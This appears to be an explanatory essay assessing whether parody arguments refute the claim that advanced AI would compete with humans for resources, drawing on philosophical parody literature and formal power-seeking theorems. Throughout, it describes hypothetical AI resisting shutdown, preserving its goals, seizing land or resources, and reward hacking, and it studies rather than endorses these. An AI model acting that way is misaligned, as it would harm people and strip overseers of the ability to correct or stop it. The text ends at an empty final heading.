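# Do parody arguments defeat the case that advanced AI would compete with humans for resources?

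## What is the argument that advanced AI would compete with humans for resources?

The resource competition argument is one of the main reasons people give for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence could be a catastrophe for humanity. According to the argument, a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would take resources that people need. It would do this even without hostility toward people, because more energy, land and raw materials would help it achieve its goal, and people already use a lot of all three.

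Two papers gave the argument its modern form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals would behave harmfully unless their designers took care to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the central idea a formulation that many later writers have adopted. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, calls that idea foundational to current research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but notes that empirical evidence for the idea is limited. Critics reply that the same reasoning would imply that corporations and foreign states cause disasters that have never happened.

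### Agents, goals and means

In this literature, an agent is anything that pursues a goal by choosing actions likely to achieve it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system this way, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, also requires an agent to make plans and carry them out using a model of the world. Thermostats and forest fires don't do this, but AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does. AlphaGo's model covers only the board, though, not money or electricity. The argument concerns systems with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models include the effects of gaining and keeping power.

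The argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that it requires only a system highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power. Carlsmith's standard is similarly low, since he counts a system as a planner with objectives if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Verbs such as "want" and "seek" are shorthand for behaviour that can be predicted this way.

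A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A means is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. Someone who waits tables to pay for medical school wants the wages as a means. A pianist and a mountaineer with nothing else in common may both want wages as a means too.

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. An AI that fails only through incompetence is not misaligned. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price while trying to do what its designers wanted.

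### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro called these shared means "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while unplugged. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these resources help with almost any goal, including winning at chess.

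Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but most have good reason to do it whatever their goals are. In his version of the argument, some means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

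He lists five. Self-preservation helps because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Goal-content integrity, his term for keeping one's present final goals, helps because an agent whose goals change will stop working for the old ones. Cognitive enhancement leads to better decisions, and technological perfection lets the agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. The last is resource acquisition.

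### The five steps

Instrumental convergence alone implies no harm to anybody. Omohundro and Bostrom both travel from it to dangerous conclusions in a few sentences, and the route is easier to inspect in five steps:

1. Usefulness: resources help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
2. Pursuit: so an advanced AI, whatever its final goal, will seek resources.
3. Rivalry: humans hold or need some of those resources.
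4. Advantage: taking them would serve the AI's goal better than trading for them or going without.
5. No restraint: nothing in the AI's goals or makeup holds it back.

If all five are true, an advanced AI would take resources that humans need, which would be catastrophic if it took enough of them.

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a bolt factory and gives it one instruction, to maximise output. The AI could make more bolts with more steel, more electricity or a second production line. Money would buy all of these, and more computing power would help the AI plan production better. Nearly the same resources would be useful for other goals. Bales and colleagues consider a system that exists to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. Bostrom's general reason is that matter and energy are raw material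 for nearly everything, and better technology can turn them into more things.

Even an agent with a small goal may have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then spend further resources on checking that it had made 32, and on checking again, with each check making it slightly more certain. It would continue as long as it expected no other action to achieve more. Defenders of the claim that resources are useful admit that there are exceptions. Bales and colleagues point out that resources do little for an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

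In the pursuit step, the AI goes from having a use for resources to trying to get them. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goal and to act accordingly. Omohundro relies on the default that a drive operates unless something contradicts it. So the factory AI orders more steel, rents servers and asks the company for that second line, as an ambitious plant manager might. Bostrom allows that an agent may not find acquiring resources worthwhile if it has no easy or inexpensive way to do so, or if its competitors are about as powerful as it is.

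The next step is that the AI and humans would compete for the same resources. Steel used for bolts is unavailable for bridges, the factory draws on the same power grid as the hospital, and the land under the nearby town could hold several more production lines. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, remarks that most resources are ultimately in space, so this step concerns the far smaller share that people hold or depend on. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources, since human bodies are matter like any other.

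The AI could buy the town's land, do without it, or take it. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others own. The advantage step requires the worse methods to gain the AI more than trade would, which depends on their odds of success and how much the AI would lose if they failed. In an invented example, suppose the land would yield 1,000 extra truckloads of bolts, and buying it would use up money worth 400 truckloads, for a net gain of 600. If the AI tries to seize the land and fails, the company shuts the factory, and the AI loses 9,000 truckloads of future production. With a probability *p* of success, seizure is worth 1,000*p* − 9,000(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than buying only when *p* is above 96%. If the AI would lose just 500 truckloads by failing, because nobody could shut the factory any more, the threshold falls to about 73%.

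A weak AI should therefore trade, so this step of the argument depends heavily on the AI being advanced. Bales and colleagues give three ways in which AI systems might become powerful enough that trade is no longer their best option. They might be far more capable than people at things like strategy or weapons design. They might be very numerous, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand control to them because they are useful. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with humans for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and stops at once if it ever expects more digits from destroying the human species.

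The remaining step, the no-restraint step, is that nothing in the AI's goals or makeup holds it back. The factory AI's goal counts only bolts, so the AI gives no weight to the townspeople's loss. Omohundro's chess robot likewise turns into a killer because its goal attaches no negative weight to murder. An AI's goals could restrain it if it also cared about the townspeople or about the law. Its makeup could restrain it if, for instance, its designers had built it to stop and ask before doing anything drastic.

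A company that built such a system would presumably have wanted it to maximise output while staying within the law and not hurting anyone. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training can go wrong even when the designers mean well. One is reward misspecification, where the designers reward something slightly different from what they want. Designers once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles picking up points instead of winning the race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater intelligence would not by itself correct the goal.

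Omohundro thought the outcome was avoidable. He expected the drives to emerge unless people counteracted them, and he recommended building AI systems with cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm.

### From useful to catastrophic

The resource competition argument usually appears inside a larger one about power. Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so resources are one form of it. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and have strategic awareness; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned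 systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The third and fourth premises lean on instrumental convergence, and David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they need a much stronger form of it than its defenders have established. He distinguishes three claims, which apply to resources as they do to other kinds of power:

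- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Bostrom's thesis joins the first two claims with the word "implying", but Thorstad thinks the second does not follow from the first. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals, and an action that serves one may undermine the others. The third claim is an even larger step. Almost everyone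 pursues money to some degree, but few people rob banks for it and hardly anyone tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because the odds are poor, but also because most people do not find world domination appealing.

Goal Realization is the same as the usefulness step, and Goal Pursuit is the same as the pursuit step. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit matches no single step. To reach it, the argument has to add rivalry, advantage and no restraint, and the AI has to want a very large amount of resources. The bank robbery example tests the no-restraint step because it grants nearly everything else. The bank holds money that Thorstad could use, and the example stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so his scruples stop him. The factory AI is in the same position with respect to the town's land, but the argument assumes that it has no scruples.

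Slight misalignment would not be enough to support that assumption. Thorstad imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which makes it misaligned but no cause for worry. The no-restraint step requires an AI that cares far too little about humans losing power, or one that values something else so much that gaining it outweighs that loss. Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems, which Thorstad also disputes.

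### Why the argument invites parodies

Little in the five steps is specific to computers. Omohundro attributes his drives to advanced AI systems of any design, and Bostrom uses the example of human beings, who also gather far more than they need to live. This reasoning seems to apply to anything that pursues goals and could use more resources, and the world has long contained powerful things of that kind without their ruining everyone else. So a critic can build a parody argument, which keeps the steps, replaces the AI with something familiar and reaches a conclusion nobody should accept. If the parody is faithful, the original argument proves too much, because its reasoning, if good, would also establish things that everyone knows to be false. Similar replies are already common. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, Katja Grace and two co-authors record the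 objection that one argument for AI risk seems to cover corporations as well, and against another they observe that powerful countries do not wipe out weaker ones. The parodies draw on four kinds of case: corporations, which pursue profit with abilities beyond any one person's; states, which have armies and neighbours; invasive species, which harm existing species as they spread; and alien civilizations, which, if they exist, might want the same matter and energy that people do.

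## When does a parody refute the argument it copies?

The most famous parody argument was made nearly a thousand years ago, against a proof of God's existence. Philosophers have debated it ever since, and much of what they have learned applies to parodies on any subject.

### Gaunilo's island

In 1078 the monk Anselm argued that God's existence follows from the idea of God. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even someone who denies that God exists understands this description, so God exists at least in that person's understanding. But if God existed only there, one could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality too. That would contradict the definition, so God exists in reality.

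Gaunilo, another monk, answered Anselm almost at once. In *Pro Insipiente*, he described a lost island with more riches than any inhabited country. Anyone can understand the description of an island than which no greater can be conceived, so the island exists in the understanding. If it existed only there, a real island would be greater. By Anselm's reasoning, the island must therefore exist in reality too.

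*Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, a short text from the University of Notre Dame, reduces the objection to two premises. The first is that if Anselm's proof is sound, we can give an equally sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. The second is that we can't give such a proof. It follows that Anselm's proof isn't sound. Few people would dispute the second premise, so the objection depends on whether the two arguments match.

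In his *Introduction* to a volume on such proofs, Graham Oppy gives a simpler pair of arguments that match almost perfectly. In the first, God is by definition a supremely perfect being, and existence is a perfection, so God exists. In the second, Rod is by definition a supremely perfect Martian, so by the same reasoning Rod exists. The arguments differ only in a definition, and a critic has as much right to define "Rod" as a believer has to define "God". There are no Martians, so something is wrong with both arguments.

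Rod's case doesn't show what is wrong with the argument. Perhaps existence isn't a perfection, or perhaps a definition can never establish that anything exists. Oppy accepts this limit but holds that a successful parody can discredit an argument without identifying its flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* gives a more elaborate example, based on the logician Kurt Gödel's formal proof of a being whose essential properties are exactly the "positive" ones. If as few as seven independent properties generate all the positive ones, parallel proofs yield 720 different God-like beings. That should worry anyone who relies on Gödel's proof, but it doesn't show which axiom to give up.

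### What has to match

A fair parody keeps the core of the original argument and varies what is incidental, which is how Govier (1985) describes the method in *Logical Analogies*. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British writer on child care. Some people argued that group care is acceptable for very young children because they adapt to it and develop normally. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old who has to run the household after her mother dies will adapt too, and nobody concludes that this was good for her. The reply works because "they adapt, so it's fine" is the core of the original argument, and the children's ages are incidental.

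Telling an argument's core from the rest takes judgement, and similar wording is a poor guide. Govier compares two arguments. In the first, Joe is famous, and anyone famous is rich, so Joe is rich. In the second, Sherlock Holmes is fictional, and anyone fictional is real, so Sherlock Holmes is real. The arguments share a grammar, but Govier expects most philosophers to deny that they share a logical form, because being fictional is not an ordinary property like being famous.

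Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, treat a parody as an argument about arguments. It concludes that two arguments are both good or both bad because they share the structure that makes them so. Sharing just any structure is not enough. Woods and Hudak discuss the philosopher Massey's point that every argument, good or bad, has some invalid form. For example, "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" is a good argument, but described coarsely enough, it is two claims followed by a third, and many bad arguments also fit that description.

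Parodies of the resource competition argument can easily go wrong in this way. More money, land and electricity would help a public library lend more books, and libraries do ask for bigger budgets, but they don't seize the shops next door. This example would refute an argument that advanced AI will take our resources simply because resources help with almost any goal, since the same reasoning applies to libraries. It doesn't refute the five-step version. The rivalry premise is true of the library, because the shopkeepers hold land it could use. But the advantage premise is false, because the police would stop a seizure and the library would lose its funding. The no-restraint premise is also false, because librarians would think it wrong to seize the shops.

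### Validity, premises and probability

A parody can damage an argument in three different ways, and each takes a different kind of parallel case.

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. To show that an argument is invalid, a critic needs only one parallel with true premises and a false conclusion. Juthe (2008) notes in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that this parallel can be imaginary, as long as the situation it describes is possible. The five-step argument doesn't look very vulnerable to this kind of refutation. If an AI seeks resources that humans hold, would do best by taking them, and has nothing holding it back, it's hard to see why it wouldn't at least try to take them.

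The premises are easier to challenge, but Woods and Hudak point out that shared structure can settle only whether two arguments are valid, not whether their premises are true. The advantage step could be false of libraries and true of AI. A parody threatens a premise only when the reason for believing it applies just as well to the parallel case. Suppose a defender supports the advantage step by saying that taking something costs less than paying for it. That reason would also apply to the library, where the step is false, so it isn't good enough. The defender needs a better one, such as the AI being too powerful for anyone to punish.

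Many arguments claim only that their premises make the conclusion likely, so one exception does little to weaken them. But a parody can still show that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion at all. Govier discusses the writer Norman Podhoretz, who argued that marijuana leads to heroin in many cases because nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. Govier thinks the reply casts doubt on Podhoretz's inference even if he never meant it to be conclusive, because he inferred a cause from a correlation. To support that inference, one would at least need to know whether marijuana smokers take up heroin more often than otherwise similar people who don't smoke it.

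Juthe stresses that even a completely successful parallel argument refutes only the original argument, not the belief it supports. God may exist even if Anselm's proof is worthless, and AI may be dangerous even if the resource competition argument is bad. Juthe adds that a parallel can show that an argument rests on an unstated false premise even when nobody can find that premise.

A parody can't replace examining an argument's steps, but it can give people a reason to examine them, much as a programmer learns from a crash that there is a bug somewhere in the code. People who consider parodies dispensable miss this benefit. They argue that Gaunilo's island adds nothing to ordinary criticism of Anselm's proof, because anyone who wants to know what is wrong with the proof must examine its steps anyway. A parody can also help when a debate is stuck. Woods and Hudak describe disputes in which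 each side dismisses the other's premises as irrelevant or as assuming what they are supposed to prove. A parallel case gives both sides something else to judge, and they may agree about it.

### Three ways to answer a parody

The defender of an argument can accept the parody's conclusion, name a relevant difference, or weaken the original claim.

A defender of the argument can't plausibly accept the conclusion of the Rod the Martian parody, but some parodies have conclusions that are less absurd than their authors think. If a critic complains that the five steps would also make us fear a well-armed gang beyond the reach of any police force, the defender can agree that we should fear such a gang.

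The most common reply to a parody is to name a relevant difference between it and the original argument. A defender of Anselm might say that one more palm tree would improve any island, so there is no greatest conceivable island, whereas there could be a greatest conceivable being. If that is right, the parody fails at its first step. But a critic can often revise the parody to avoid the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the island with a being that is as great as possible except that it creates a fixed number of universes, say seven. The palm tree reply has much less force against this being, and the critic can describe a different one for every number.

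The philosopher Alvin Plantinga took the third way out. He conceded that his version of the argument doesn't prove that God exists, and claimed only that it shows belief in God to be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it doesn't show that either, because anyone who doubts that the belief is rational will have the same doubt about the argument's premise. A defender of the resource competition argument could likewise retreat from "almost any advanced AI would take our resources" to "some advanced AIs might". That is much easier to defend, and it may still be alarming, since even a 10% chance of catastrophe is a lot. But the defender can't then go back to the stronger conclusion.

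Of the three replies, naming a difference is the easiest to abuse. Any two things differ in countless ways, so a defender can always find something to point to. Woods and Hudak require the difference to affect the validity of the argument. For an argument with disputed premises, it makes sense to ask for somewhat more:

1. The difference bears on a named step. An AI runs on computer chips and a library doesn't, but this alone doesn't make any of the five steps true of one and false of the other.
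2. The defender didn't invent it for the occasion. There should be some reason to believe in it apart from the wish to escape the parody. The threat of punishment passes, because it explains the behaviour of burglars as well as libraries.
3. There is evidence that it holds. "Nobody will be able to stop an advanced AI" bears directly on the advantage step, and writers such as Omohundro and Bostrom were discussing very powerful systems from the start. That still doesn't make it true.

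Critics also need to show that their parallel case satisfies the steps they say it does. Listing things that wanted resources and did no great harm doesn't show this by itself.

### Twenty safe cases

Suppose a critic finds 20 parallel cases that satisfy the usefulness and pursuit steps, and none ended in catastrophe. Such a list can look like strong statistical evidence about the next case.

One standard answer is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here *s* is 0 and *n* is 20, so the probability of catastrophe is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

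The rule assumes that every trial, including the next one, has the same unknown rate of catastrophe *r*, and that before the first trial every value of *r* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of 20 safe trials in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰, so low values of *r* now look more likely than high ones. Averaging *r*, with each value weighted by that probability, gives 1/22.

Suppose that none of the 20 cases satisfied rivalry, advantage or no restraint. Someone who thinks the five steps together almost guarantee catastrophe and someone who thinks they are harmless would both have expected all 20 cases to be safe, so the record can't favour either view. No trials bear on their disagreement, and for zero trials Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. The rule gives that figure whenever there are no data, so it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

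Similarly, a safety inspector who has seen 20 gas leaks cause no explosions in rooms without a flame has learned almost nothing about a leak next to a lit stove.

The answer would change if some of the cases had satisfied all five steps. If five had, and all five had turned out fine, the rule would give 1/7, or about 14%. If all 20 had, the figure of 4.5% would be appropriate, and it would count against the resource competition argument. It would also matter whether the cases were independent, because 20 organisations in one country, under the same police and courts, may be closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

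None of the 20 cases got past the second step, but they do show that usefulness and pursuit don't usually lead to catastrophe by themselves. That is a serious problem for anyone who argues from those two steps alone. The cases also suggest that the other three steps don't normally accompany the first two. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could reasonably start from 4.5%. But people do know other things about AI, and the argument is about what those things imply.

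### Which cases to count

A reference class is the group of past cases used to predict a new one. Sometimes choosing one is easy. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure because it was clear which children to count. Advanced AI has no comparable set of records, so people disagree about which cases belong in its reference class.

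In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, group AI with ordinary technologies. Cars, planes and electricity became much safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and Barnett and colleagues expect the same of AI. Their essay is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers who expect AI to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent AI belongs in a different class, because people will get only "one try". If an AI is too weak to kill everyone, its makers can learn from their mistakes, but once it is strong enough, a serious mistake leaves nobody to fix it.

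This difference, if it is real, is relevant, because cars are a good guide to AI only if people would survive AI's failures and learn from them, as they did with cars. Barnett and colleagues answer with a parity argument. Suppose people engineered each generation of their descendants to be more intelligent than the last, until the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. That project would also have a "before" and an "after", but people would have more than one try at making it safe, because they could notice and correct problems at many intermediate stages.

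The parallel with cars and planes shows that an eventual gap in power doesn't mean humans get only one try. It doesn't show that AI will pass through the intermediate stages slowly enough for people to make corrections, or that failures at those stages will resemble later ones. If either assumption is false, more examples of safe technologies won't help the parody.

### Parables about AI

People who fear AI also use many analogies, and these need to pass the same tests. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, fly to a planet that Trapaucius seeded with life long ago. When he last visited, 20,000 years earlier, its inhabitants had bows and arrows. He is sure they can't have become dangerous since then, and resents the resources that the ship's defences use.

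He argues partly from a safe track record. His ship holds together, his meals go where they should and his space stations don't kill their visitors. He concludes that the galaxy is "by default a normal and comfortable place". Klurl replies that each of these outcomes has a cause. Space stations are safe because competent builders design them to be safe, but nobody designed the planet's inhabitants to suit machines.

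Trapaucius objects that this proves too much. Most ways of arranging the ship's atoms would produce a cloud of gas, so Klurl should expect them both to die in the next instant. Klurl answers that the cases differ because the stability of matter rules out nearly all of those arrangements, and machines have observed that stability to great precision for a very long time. His answer passes all three tests because it bears on the inference from "most possibilities are bad" to "expect a bad outcome", he didn't make it up to win the argument, and there is overwhelming evidence for it.

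So a safe record is good evidence about a new case when whatever produced the record also applies there. In the story, the planet's inhabitants have thousands of nuclear weapons, and some years later they start building a superintelligence that could have threatened the whole galaxy. Before they finish, a device that Trapaucius had unknowingly buried on the planet destroys them. Every machine carries hidden circuitry that prevents such threats. The galaxy's safe record therefore had a cause that neither traveller knew about, and that cause also applied to the new case. People can't always name the safeguards that protect them, so even an unexplained safe record deserves some weight.

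The story is very weak evidence about real AI, because Yudkowsky decided how it would end. Trapaucius also doesn't represent many people who are optimistic about AI. He thinks any mind would naturally let its creator correct its goals, whereas AI developers can point to training that is meant to produce this behaviour. That difference bears directly on the no-restraint step. How well the training works is an empirical question that no dialogue can settle.

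Barnett and colleagues make a broader complaint of this kind about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the chapter that argues for misalignment, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". The complaint is fair where the book makes claims about what is likely. A made-up case can show that an inference is invalid, because one possible counterexample is enough, but it can't show how often something happens. In response to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to dragons, which will roast their captors once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slowly maturing dragons would be easier to make safe, because dragons don't exist.

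Another of the book's analogies uses a real process, natural selection. Nobody could easily have predicted from it that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals of a trained AI will be similarly hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

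The difference in mechanism is well established and bears on how closely training controls goals, so it weakens the analogy with evolution. The upbringing analogy needs the same scrutiny, because children start with brains that evolution has already shaped to learn from other humans, and an AI doesn't start with such a brain.

Barnett and colleagues also use a parody. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour from today's AI systems is weak evidence about their motives, because many possible goals would lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, since many possible goals would lead someone to share cookies.

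The cookie parody refutes the bare claim that behaviour is weak evidence of motive whenever many goals could explain it. But Yudkowsky and Soares gave another reason, that developers trained the AI repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming generous with cookies, and people have long experience of coworkers who bring in food. This difference affects how well we can infer motive from behaviour, it was part of the original argument, and the training certainly took place. It makes friendly conversation weaker evidence than the cookies, but still some evidence, because training a system to sound friendly may also make it friendly.

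## Which agents do the formal results say will seek resources?

If the resource competition argument covers every capable agent, a single library that doesn't compete for resources is enough to refute it. An argument that covers only agents in some special position is much harder to refute, because a critic has to find a parallel case in the same position. Phrases like "almost any goal" could fit either reading. Several researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into theorems, which have to specify the agents they cover.

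### Counting goals

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The agent collects a state's reward for every time step it spends there, so the rewards represent its final goal. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns at least as much reward as any other.

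In a simplified version of their main example, the agent can first go up, left or right. Going up leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. Going left leads to a room with one resting place, and going right leads to a room with two, either of which it can stay in. The agent is so patient that only its final resting place matters.

Suppose the rewards for the four final places are 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them, each representing a different goal, and the agent always heads for the 4. The 4 is in the shutdown state for 6 goals, in the left room for 6, and in the right room for 12. So 18 of the 24 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and going right is optimal twice as often as going left.

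Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking any reward function and listing every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Going right is better for most reward functions if it is better in at least as many of these versions as going left is. This holds because, in any version where left is better, swapping the left room's reward with that of one place on the right produces a version where right is better. Each version where left is better is therefore matched by a different one where right is better, and the second place on the right adds some more versions where right is better. The same reasoning works whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after another.

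Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, γ is how much the agent values the next time step relative to this one, and E is an average over possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for starting in *s*, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Each place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because the agent can choose between two places.

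The tendency can be very strong when there are many alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the reshuffled goals in the original example. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of situations, perhaps one goal in a million makes dying immediately optimal.

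The proofs by Turner and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can see which state it is in and behaves optimally, and that the environment has enough symmetry for one set of options to contain a copy of another. The shutdown result also assumes a very patient agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time saving up to invest in better chess. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only if it cares about games far in the future. Turner and Tadepalli later proved similar tendencies for many kinds of agent that don't behave optimally, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

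These assumptions aren't specific to computers. If a company can never leave liquidation, most reward functions make it optimal for the company to avoid it. Companies do try to avoid liquidation, so this result doesn't count against the theorem. The theorems support the usefulness step and, for the agents they cover, part of the pursuit step. But the example includes no competitors, so it can't support rivalry. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

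An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, deals directly with resources. Their model divides the world into regions. At each time step, the agent allocates resources among the regions, and its actions there change the regions and produce resources for the next step. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, where people live. It will still strip that region if this yields more resources than it uses up and the agent can use the surplus elsewhere. This result is closer to the conclusion of the resource competition argument, but only because the model assumes the hardest steps, namely that the agent has no reason to spare the region and that it gains more by stripping the region than by leaving it alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems with such specific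 assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish much less than the catastrophic pursuit of power that the larger argument about AI requires. He objects partly that they are mainly about shutdown. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it couldn't save any whales while switched off. Resistance to shutdown would make a dangerous AI harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the AI is dangerous.

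He also describes an environment where counting leads to a strange conclusion. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland adds ten resting places to the three in the left and right rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland for 10 of every 13 reshuffled goals, or about 77%. By the same reasoning, most agents would walk into Dreamland.

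If agents would choose to count sheep just because there are ten ways to do it, the danger is easy to fix. But a sensible agent would probably see the ten ways as much the same, and care about them no more than it cares about being shut down. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the prediction that they would avoid shutdown was based on the number of states too.

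Thorstad's third complaint is that reshuffling an agent's values doesn't show how the agent is likely to act. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reshuffled goals that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

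Turner and colleagues partly concede this. Their theorems count all goals equally, but they note that some goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. So the theorems are most informative to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. The no-restraint step depends on what training does, and Thorstad's objection shows that the theorems can't replace evidence about that. The objection doesn't show that training will give AI good goals.

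Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gets weaker results even for an agent with random desires. Gallow assigns each possible outcome a random value, independently of the others and from a distribution symmetric around the same average. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If it can only seize the town's land or leave it alone, there is a 50% chance that it prefers to seize it.

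But Gallow does find that an agent with random desires is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. The bias against chance arises because a gamble's expected value averages good and bad outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low, while the value of a certain outcome can be either. Suppose an agent can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes, and the values of all five outcomes come from the same bell curve. It will choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

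A bias of this size is far from a guarantee. Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. The results also don't clearly favour taking things from humans, because a fight leaves a lot to chance, though winning it might leave less to chance afterwards. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

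### Free resources and costly ones

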